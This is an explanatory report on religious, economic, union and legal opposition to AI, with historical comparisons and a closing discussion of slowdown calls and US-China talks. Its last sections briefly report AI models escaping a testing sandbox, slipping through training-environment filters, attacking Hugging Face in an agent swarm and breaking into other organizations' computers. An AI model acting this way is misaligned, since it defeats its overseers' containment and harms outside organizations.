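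The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress used a budget bill to propose a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

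Only Congress or a court can set aside a state law, not an executive order, so an Illinois employer still has to obey the state's rules while any dispute continues. The threat could still make other states hesitate. The order also called for officials to propose a bill overriding state laws, but the proposal was to exempt most state rules on data center construction. Even if Congress passed such a bill, local councils could keep refusing permits.

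### Union contracts

A union contract can limit a technology that the law allows. Workers accept set pay, hours and conditions for several years, and the employer accepts restrictions that an arbitrator or court can enforce. If the two sides can't agree, the workers may strike. Three recent American contracts show how much the terms can differ.

| Contract | Limits on technology | What workers get |
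|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios, 2023 | Studios may not treat AI as the writer of a script, or require writers to use it | Studios must tell writers when material they provide came from AI |
| International Longshoremen's Association and East and Gulf Coast ports, until 2030 | Ports may not use fully automated equipment | Ports must protect jobs when they add partly automated equipment |
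| Culinary Union and the large Las Vegas casino companies, 2023 | No general ban | Advance notice of new technology, a chance to retrain, and $2,000 in severance for each year worked |

Hollywood writers won their terms on AI after a 148-day strike. The contract lets a writer use AI if the studio agrees, and the writers did not ask for a ban on it in scriptwriting. The contract mainly prevents a studio from having AI produce a draft and then paying a person less to polish it. It left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and it can't make a studio commission as many scripts as before.

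The dockworkers have the most restrictive contract of the three, although it covers cranes and other port machinery more than chatbots. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, and a long port closure would have been extremely expensive for much of the American economy, which gave them power that few workers have. West Coast dockworkers had accepted automation in 2008, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now use automated equipment. As with data centers, where the technology is used depends partly on who can refuse it.

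The casino workers' severance makes automation more expensive but probably won't prevent much of it. If a casino replaced 100 workers who had each been there for ten years, it would owe them $2 million. If the machines saved $40,000 a year per worker, or $4 million a year in total, the casino would recover the severance in six months. The payment matters a lot to someone who has just lost a job, but a company that expects the machines to last for years would still buy them.

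Contracts also cover only a minority of workers, since few Americans belong to a union (about 6% in private companies). A unionized employer may lose business to a rival that automates freely, which gives the union a reason to moderate its demands. The number of jobs such clauses have saved is hard to measure, because nobody knows which machines employers would otherwise have bought.

Workers in Germany have some power over workplace technology even without striking. In companies that have a works council, a body elected by employees, management must get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. But in 2024, a Hamburg labor court ruled that one council had no right to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT, because they were using private accounts through a web browser and the company couldn't see what they typed.

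### Religious exemptions at work

An American worker without a union may still be able to refuse AI for religious reasons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to make reasonable exceptions for employees' religious beliefs and practices, unless an exception would cause "undue hardship". The belief must be sincere and conflict with a job requirement, but it doesn't have to involve God, belong to an organized religion, or be shared by other members of the worker's religion.

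For decades, many courts let employers refuse a religious exception if it would cost more than a trivial amount. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a Christian mail carrier who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that an exception would cause "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Judges must consider the exception itself and the employer's size, nature and operating costs. A cost that would seriously burden a small shop could therefore be too minor to count for a large company.

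*Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) describes two workers who have obtained exemptions from using AI. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, belongs to the Unitarian Universalists, whose members don't have to share a creed. Maus cited religious, environmental and ethical objections to AI, and the employer granted the exemption in May 2026.

David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, got a similar exemption on September 25. He has been a humanist for about 30 years, committed to human well-being and reason without belief in a god. He objected that generative AI takes over thinking and decisions for which people should be responsible, and also cited its effects on jobs, the environment and creativity. He doesn't object to simpler tools like autocorrect.

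The university had not required Durman to use AI. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, that he had heard "mounting suggestions" about the tools and wanted to act before using them became compulsory. If the dispute had gone to court, a judge might have found that he did not yet have a job requirement to be excused from. As Yona (2026) notes in *A Win for the Human(ist)s*, it didn't go to court, so it sets no legal precedent.

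The exemption is also narrow. Durman doesn't have to use AI in his own work, but the university may still expect him to attend meetings about AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that rely on it. Microsoft says the university has made its AI tools available across a campus with more than 33,000 employees, so excusing one employee has almost no effect on how much AI the university uses.

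These two approvals are weak evidence of how often employers agree to such requests, because a worker whose employer refuses may give in or quit without telling a reporter. No judge has ruled on Maus's or Durman's objection to AI, but two older rulings suggest what might matter to a court.

In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia who had retired rather than use a hand scanner to record his working hours. Butcher, an evangelical Christian, associated the scanner with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. The company already let two miners with injured hands use a keypad instead, so it could have let him do the same at no extra cost.

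Later that year another federal appeals court ruled against Paul Fallon, a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine. He believed he should not harm his own body and that the vaccine might do more harm than good. The judges considered this a medical belief, not a religious one. An employee whose only objection is that AI is bad for the brain could lose for a similar reason, whereas Durman could point to a worldview he had held for decades.

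The federal agency that enforces Title VII distinguishes religious beliefs from personal preferences and political or economic views. Someone who refuses to use AI only because it might eliminate jobs therefore has no religious claim under the law. But a religious person may also have economic reasons, and those reasons don't by themselves make the religious belief insincere.

Catholics who don't want to use AI at work can't simply cite Pope Leo XIV, who has never told them to avoid it. Michael Naughton, who directs a center for Catholic studies in Minnesota, thinks it would be a mistake to read the encyclical as granting a general right to refuse. A Catholic employee could still claim an exemption based on a sincere personal belief, even if the Church doesn't teach it.

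Exemptions will probably get harder to obtain as AI improves. Suppose an administrator can edit ten grant applications a week without AI, and colleagues with AI can edit twelve each. Excusing the administrator costs the university little. If each colleague could edit fifty, the university would need four more people working without AI to match one colleague's output, which looks much more like a substantial cost. The University of Kentucky has already said it may review exemptions as technology and jobs change.

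### Which kinds of opposition can stop AI

Only some of these methods can actually stop a use of AI, and all of them have limits.

| Method | Can it stop a use of AI? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a permit, or a moratorium | It can stop a building. The company can often run the same AI from somewhere else. | A town, county or state |
| State law | Yes, as with AI therapy in Illinois, but most laws only add costs and duties. | One state, unless Congress or a court overrides the law |
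| Union contract | Yes, if the union is strong enough. Weaker contracts make automation slower or more expensive. | The employers that signed, until the contract ends |
| Religious exemption | Only for the person who asks. | One employee's own work |

Banning data centers is the method of opposition that has attracted the most people, but it is not the best way to stop particular uses of AI. If a town bans them because residents fear for their jobs, the ban doesn't protect those jobs, since local employers can still buy AI services from a company whose computers are in another state. The ban does protect residents from the noise and from any strain on the local water supply. People who object mainly to AI at work or in therapy would usually gain more from a contract or state law that restricts those uses.

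Religious and economic objectors can work together most easily on a ballot measure, because voters don't have to give a reason. A Baptist who thinks AI has a part in the end times and a retired electrician worried about the power bill can vote for the same ban. Nobody has measured how many people voted for religious reasons in November, and the public arguments were mostly about electricity, water, noise and taxes.

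Cooperation is more open in the Philippines, where farmers and Indigenous Aeta communities started a petition in August 2026 against a planned 1,600-hectare AI industrial hub in Tarlac province. They fear the hub will take their land. Faith groups and environmental activists also oppose it. The alliance between American unions and the Catholic Church has broader aims. It seeks bargaining rights and human oversight wherever employers use AI, but it needs employers or legislators to agree.

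Title VII requires an employer to distinguish religious objections from purely economic ones, although Durman's concern for human reason and his concern about jobs came from the same beliefs. A worker concerned only about jobs would need a union or a new law.

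## What happened when earlier technologies met such opposition

Opposition to AI is too recent to show how long its effects last. A town that refuses a data center in 2026 may accept one in 2030. Embryonic stem cells, genetically modified crops, cargo-handling machines and nuclear power all met religious, economic or local objections decades ago, so their histories show what objectors stopped and for how long.

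### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so doctors hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, by destroying embryos a few days old. In their *Bishops' Statement on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (USCCB, 2008), the American Catholic bishops called destroying embryos for their cells "a gravely immoral act", even if it helped patients.

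Objectors to stem cell research had a sympathetic president, who controlled federal research money. In *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, Bush (2001) said the government would pay for work only on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), "where the life and death decision has already been made". Companies, charities and states could still pay for new lines.

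Researchers disagree about how much this slowed American science. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the papers that cited key early studies and compared them with papers in a similar field that the policy did not affect. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly from 2001 to 2003. It then recovered, largely because of elite universities and scientists with foreign partners.

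Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same share as in the comparison field. The two results can be reconciled because a sharp early drop hardly affects the total. Scientists worldwide published only 42 of the 1,847 papers in the first five years after the 1998 discovery.

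States replaced much of the missing federal money. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years, or $300 million a year. Federal funding for embryonic stem cell research was then about $25 million a year, according to Oransky, in *California OKs stem cell measure*. Research became concentrated in a few states. American researchers also worked more with colleagues in countries with permissive rules, such as Canada, Britain and Israel.

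Tighter national restrictions seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding limits. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where laws or cultural norms held back embryonic stem cell research. From 1999 to 2010, those countries produced only 11% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells. Much of the embryonic work still went ahead in other countries.

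Scientists had already found a substitute by the time President Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009. In 2007 several teams turned ordinary adult skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. Shinya Yamanaka, who led the Japanese work, has said he was motivated partly by unease about destroying embryos. In *Stem Cells and Hope for Patients*, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops welcomed the new cells as ethically and scientifically better.

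Whether reprogrammed cells can fully replace embryonic stem cells is still in dispute. In January 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines while it considered how much researchers still needed them. NIH (2026) noted that its support for embryonic cells had been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for reprogrammed cells was rising. The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that scientists still need embryonic cells as a standard of comparison, and that treatments made from them had reached late-stage trials for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes.

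The religious objection to embryonic stem cell research delayed American work by a few years and probably encouraged the search for an alternative. Its most lasting result is a ban on federal money for destroying embryos in research, which Congress has kept since the mid-1990s under presidents of both parties. The ban is narrow, and the NIH has approved 503 embryonic lines for use in research it funds, many of them created after 2001 with non-federal money.

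### Genetically modified crops

European shoppers and environmental groups worried that genetically modified (GM) crops might harm health or wildlife, and many small farmers feared dependence on a few seed companies. Britain's mad cow crisis had recently made people distrust official assurances about food.

Opponents could pressure supermarkets and national governments. In their history of the dispute, Joseph Murphy and Les Levidow describe how protests led large food retailers to take GM ingredients out of their own brands. New GM products also needed approval at European level, which national governments could withhold if enough of them acted together. The EU approved nine varieties from 1994 to 1998 and then stopped, according to *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system* by Global Farmer Network, a group that favors GM crops.

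In June 1999 five EU governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals of genetically modified organisms until stricter rules on labeling and tracing were in place. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, and it denied that one existed when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. The WTO panel found that a moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO 2006). By the time of the ruling, the EU had tightened its rules, and approvals had resumed in 2004.

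Approvals resumed, but Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still hard to find in European shops four years after the ruling. Retailers had no reason to anger customers when ordinary soy and maize cost them little more. Since 2015, EU countries have also been able to ban farmers from growing EU-approved GM crops, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory. Europe produces little GM maize, most of it in Spain.

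Animal feed is a large exception. European farmers import tens of millions of tonnes of soy products a year, most of them genetically modified, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat and milk. In the United States, more than 90% of the land planted with maize and soybeans grows GM varieties. European opposition kept GM crops out of most of the continent's fields and shops for more than 25 years, but they still entered its food supply as feed, and the opposition did not slow their spread in America.

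### Machines on the docks

West Coast dockworkers in the 1950s feared that machines would take their jobs. Their contracts and customs limited the weight of each load, set minimum crew sizes and sometimes made crews handle the same cargo twice. The union now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represented dockworkers along the whole coast, so shipping companies could not avoid a strike by using another US Pacific port.

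The union's leader, Harry Bridges, decided to trade away these restrictions rather than defend them. According to FoundSF's local history *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Bridges and his colleagues thought they could resist machines for only so long before a showdown. Under the 1960 agreement, reproduced in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), employers could change working methods and use labor-saving devices. In return, they guaranteed work for the existing workforce and paid $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

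The agreement did not block any machines, and the union soon wanted more of them. It complained that employers were raising output by making crews work harder instead of buying equipment. In 1963 Bridges demanded forklifts and other machinery, and the employers resisted, according to Air Freight News.

Shipping containers later let companies move the packing and unpacking of cargo from the docks to places where other workers could do it for less. In 1971 and 1972 the dockworkers closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days, largely over who would do this work. The 1960 agreement protected full union members much better than the casual workers who filled in on busy days, and it did little for young people who might have become dockworkers if crews had stayed large.

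For full members, the protection has lasted more than 60 years. The employers' summary, the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, describes a guaranteed weekly income for registered dockworkers who can't get full-time work, including those displaced by technology. The contract also gives the union the job of maintaining and repairing the robots.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radiation and waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years. In the United States they could speak at licensing hearings, sue, or persuade state and local officials not to cooperate. In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant, and New York's governor supported the county. The utility spent more than $5 billion on the plant, which never sold power commercially.

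Few cases are as clear as Shoreham. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and they had stopped ordering new ones before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates were high, and construction costs kept rising.

Opponents delayed projects and won stricter safety rules, but how much this contributed to that rise is disputed. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled over a longer period, mainly because crews on site got less done. MIT News reports that later plants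 built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although builders would normally expect practice to lower costs.

These findings count against the idea that protesters made nuclear power too expensive to compete, but they don't rule out safety rules as a cause. If a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, crews may stand idle or redo their work, and the added cost shows up as low productivity. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had strong political support and little effective local resistance, yet they cost more than twice their original budget, so large overruns can evidently happen without protests.

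Other countries went ahead with nuclear power. France built more than 50 reactors from the 1970s onward, and China is now building dozens. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the late 2000s. Coal plants supplied much of the power that the canceled reactors would have provided, and coal's air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Opinion has since softened. To match the power its data centers use, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the reactor's owner plans to restart.

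### What made opposition effective

| Case | Whose agreement the technology needed | What people used instead | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | The federal government's, but only for federal money | Existing cell lines, then reprogrammed adult cells | A few years for research output, about 30 years for the ban on paying to destroy embryos |
| GM crops | Enough European governments to win a vote | Ordinary crops | More than 25 years in fields and shops, with little effect on feed |
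| Cargo machines | The union's, at every port on the coast | Nothing, since the machines came anyway | More than 60 years of guaranteed pay |
| Nuclear power | Federal regulators', and often state and local officials' | Coal and gas | About three decades without a successful new order, partly for other reasons |

Opponents did best when a technology needed someone's approval to go ahead and the public lost little by doing without it. European governments could block genetically modified crops by withholding approval, and shoppers barely noticed their absence. Bush could withhold only federal money from embryonic stem cell research, and other funders could replace that money.

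A single point of approval can also work against opponents. In France, the national government and the state-owned utility were both committed to nuclear power, and protesters had few other officials to appeal to. American protesters could turn to a county, a state, a federal agency and the courts.

Four cases can't establish a general rule, particularly since these four are famous partly because opposition seemed to matter. In vitro fertilization has produced more than ten million babies even though the Catholic Church condemns it, partly because it often destroys embryos. Many patients paid for it themselves, and couples who wanted a child of their own often had no close substitute. That fits the pattern, but with so few cases and so many differences between them, other explanations would fit too. Luck also mattered, since the dispute over embryos might look very different today if Yamanaka's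 method had failed.

### How AI compares

AI companies can usually release a model without asking permission, so opponents have to persuade a government to act, which is harder than persuading it to do nothing. Regulators can still intervene, as Italy's data protection authority did in March 2023 when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In the meantime, some Italians had used software that hid their location to reach it. Blocking answers from a computer abroad is much harder than testing a shipload of maize at the border.

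AI also has far more users than GM food had in Europe in 1998. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients without taking away anything customers valued. A government that banned chatbots would take a tool from people who use it every day, including many who say they dislike AI.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. This concentration in principle gives governments more control over AI hardware than they ever had over seeds. But the governments that could use that control, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, also profit from the industry. A church or union that wanted to restrict chip exports would first have to win over one of these governments.

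Like nuclear plants, large data centers need land, power and often local consent. A town that refused a reactor usually kept it away from residents, but refusing a data center doesn't keep AI out of local workplaces.

Withholding public research money would do little to slow AI development, because companies and investors pay for it. Governments have more influence as customers, because a public hospital or school system can refuse to buy a product.

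Many uses of AI have substitutes. A clinic can employ a human therapist, a publisher can hire an illustrator, and a drug company might use a specialized program instead of a general model. AI is easiest to give up where people are nearly as good and not much more expensive, or where customers want a person anyway. Reprogrammed stem cells improved over time, which made it easier to give up embryonic ones. AI may instead become harder to give up, as each new model makes the human alternative look slower and more expensive.

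The dockworkers whose jobs the machines threatened could also stop the ships. The people likely to lose work to AI, such as bookkeepers and translators, are scattered among thousands of employers and can't shut down a data center. The engineers who build the models and the technicians who run the chip factories could cause far more disruption, but most of them are well paid and would have to strike mainly for other people's jobs.

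## Whether public opposition makes AI less dangerous

People who fear extinction mostly want companies to develop frontier models more slowly. Religious and economic objectors usually want something narrower, such as no data center nearby, no chatbot that poses as a friend, or a say for workers before their employer brings in AI. Pope Leo XIV is a partial exception, since he sometimes asks for slower development too. Objectors could therefore get most of what they want without reducing existential risk much.

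### What each demand would change

The table compares five common demands. The risk ratings are rough, because nobody has measured how much meeting any of these demands would change the chance of a catastrophe.

| Demand | What it restricts | Would it lower existential risk? | Benefits it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Development of frontier models | Probably, if all the leading companies pause and use the time to improve safety | Medical and scientific advances that need better models come later |
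| Data center moratorium | New buildings in one town, state or country | A little, if it reduces total computing power. Not if the buildings go elsewhere. | Slower or more expensive AI services, local tax revenue, construction jobs |
| Job protections | How employers use AI | Hardly at all for a misaligned system, but they might slow people's gradual loss of influence | Some productivity, and cheaper goods and services |
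| Limits on AI companions | One kind of product | Very little | Comfort for some lonely people |
| Refusal to use AI at work | One worker's tasks | Almost not at all | The time AI would have saved |

A data center moratorium is the hardest to judge, because companies need computing power both to train models and to serve customers. If a moratorium made computing power scarce, each company would decide which use to cut. If companies protected training by restricting service to customers, the moratorium would limit deployment more than development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of a new model led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was protecting training.

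A law or contract that keeps people in important jobs might help prevent the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, though only for as long as it lasts. A training pause would do little about that loss, since employers could keep replacing people with existing models.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that people with very different objections to AI could sign. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

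The signatories, listed by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, included:

- the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell
- the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose model explains how automation can lower wages
- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
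- the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the top US military officer.

The two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, correspond fairly closely to the two disputes about AI, over its danger and its legitimacy. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe, but most people thought its owners would keep all the gains, the prohibition would stay in place. The preamble, which Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity alongside extinction, so people could sign without believing in all of these dangers.

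The statement also would not prohibit other AI. Moore, for instance, wants powerful tools that cure diseases. But if Amodei is right that the largest medical gains will come from very general systems, the prohibition would delay many cures.

In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who had no opinion.

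The main argument for such a coalition is that each side has something the other lacks. Voters have shown they will turn out against data centers, whereas warnings about extinction came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages. Scientists who fear extinction can give legislators a reason to regulate training, which a dispute over a power line can't. Some laws would also help both sides. Unions and safety researchers, for example, would both benefit if companies had to disclose serious AI failures.

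The coalition's main weakness is that the statement doesn't specify how to recognize a model too close to superintelligence, who would enforce the prohibition, or how to measure public buy-in. Signatories might well disagree once they had to write a law. A union might accept superintelligence in return for a large public stake in it, while an evangelical who considers building it immoral would not.

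### How opposition could backfire

Opposition could move AI work to places or companies that take less care. When Singapore paused new data centers, developers built in Malaysia, and restricting AI training in one country might likewise move it to another. Within a country, pressure may be greatest on companies that admit their failures, because protesters and reporters can quote the admissions. Companies that publish less could then gain an advantage.

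In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a related argument for staying near the front of the race. He writes that a leading company can draw its rivals toward safer practices, partly because talented people prefer to work for it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei heads a leading company, so the argument serves his interests, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the effect on safety or on speed is larger.

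Opposition could also stop useful applications while frontier training continues. If protesters persuaded a hospital to give up an AI that reads scans, some patients might be diagnosed later, while the company that made it would go on training its next model with investors' money. Widespread refusal would eventually reduce that funding, since investors expect customers to pay for AI. But about half of American adults use chatbots, so refusal on that scale looks unlikely.

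The issue could also become partisan. President Trump already treats people who fear an AI takeover and people who oppose data centers as one movement. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He also compared the warnings to those about climate change. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, they may oppose testing rules they would otherwise have accepted.

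That hasn't fully happened yet. Most Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and Ted Cruz called its risks frightening. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions. But local fights over data centers have lately helped Democrats more than Republicans, so a closer alliance with those campaigns would increase this danger.

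### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The same month, senior employees of several leading AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

On September 12 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons, reported by Boak (2026) in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted three things:

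- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of development.
- The United States would coordinate with China on safety, while keeping its export controls.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

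Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation. Their lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if the companies use private agreements to decide how to keep it safe.

The suit matters because an agreement is the obvious way out of the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Public statements of support may not legally count as an agreement, but the threat of a suit still gives companies a reason to act separately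 or leave the matter to the government.

### Competition with China

Trump rejected CEOs' calls for an AI slowdown within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said only China was happy about the opposition to AI and warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". Vice President JD Vance spoke of an arms race with China and suspected that companies begging for regulation were offering a "Trojan horse".

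People can accept the argument about China and still believe AI is dangerous. Advanced AI could give a country a large military and economic advantage, and China has no obvious reason to stop because America does. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States paused alone for a year, it could lose the whole lead, and an authoritarian state might then be the first to have superintelligence. This is one reason Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause.

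The argument that America must beat China in the AI race is a stronger reply to objections about jobs and electricity bills than to the fear of extinction. Winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built. If Yudkowsky is right about misaligned superintelligence, it would kill Americans wherever it was built. People who take that danger seriously can still prefer an American lead, but only if they think American companies would use it to be more careful.

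A short lead is also a reason to negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is that long, so the United States would need a deal with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause is meant to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

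Amodei seems to think that careful choices at home could make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports no major breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a further dialogue in November to include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

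None of this limits what either country may train. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how much the two leaders still disagreed in public. Xi's call may be sincere, but China also gives up little by making it, since a slower race would help whichever country was behind.

Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technology before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missiles, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but a satellite can't show whether the computers inside are training a frontier model or recommending videos. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, which rival governments would be reluctant to grant.

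American public opposition could help or hurt these talks. A president whose voters want AI to slow down has more reason to make a deal. But if the Chinese government expected protesters and town councils to slow American companies anyway, it would have less reason to offer anything in return.

### What delay achieved

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. The second lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had found a gap in the filters around a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

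On November 30 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. Both descriptions could be right, since a delay can cost a company a lot commercially and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland compares the delay with waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to help build later ones.

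| Measure | Median delay | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic's other research and development continues |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | The company keeps the rule throughout the period of very fast AI progress |
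| 60–90-day waiting period, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model |

The first estimate is so low mainly because researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models while the large training run is on hold. The run then presumably starts in January with better methods. If progress depended mostly on large training runs, the delay would be closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay and says the waiting periods are highly uncertain.

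The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy. Preventing one theft could be worth far more than three days. Bostrom's calculations showed that waiting is worthwhile only if the danger falls in the meantime, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether it has.

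The delay probably does little harm, for the same reason. If better models arrive only a few days later, the cures they might help find are also delayed by only a few days. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI leads to deaths is much stronger against a pause of several years.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Data center opponents are therefore targeting an important resource, but a town council can only block the construction of a data center. It can't reserve computers in other towns for hospitals or stop companies from using them to design the next model.

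### Public pressure or fear inside the companies

Safety concerns inside the companies explain these pauses better than public opposition does. OpenAI paused both times because of something its models had done. Amodei said Anthropic delayed because it wanted to meet a higher standard, not because of an incident. Neither company cited jobs, electricity bills or religious objections as a reason.

OpenAI also kept expanding deployment while its training was paused. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on September 29 the company introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life, including a new personal assistant. This suggests that OpenAI was not responding to people who dislike AI at work or in their homes.

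But concern inside a company is not always enough. The same day, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. Altman suggested a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, after former researchers' warnings had spread widely online and employees had resigned. The insiders' warnings were harder to ignore once the public and Congress had heard them.

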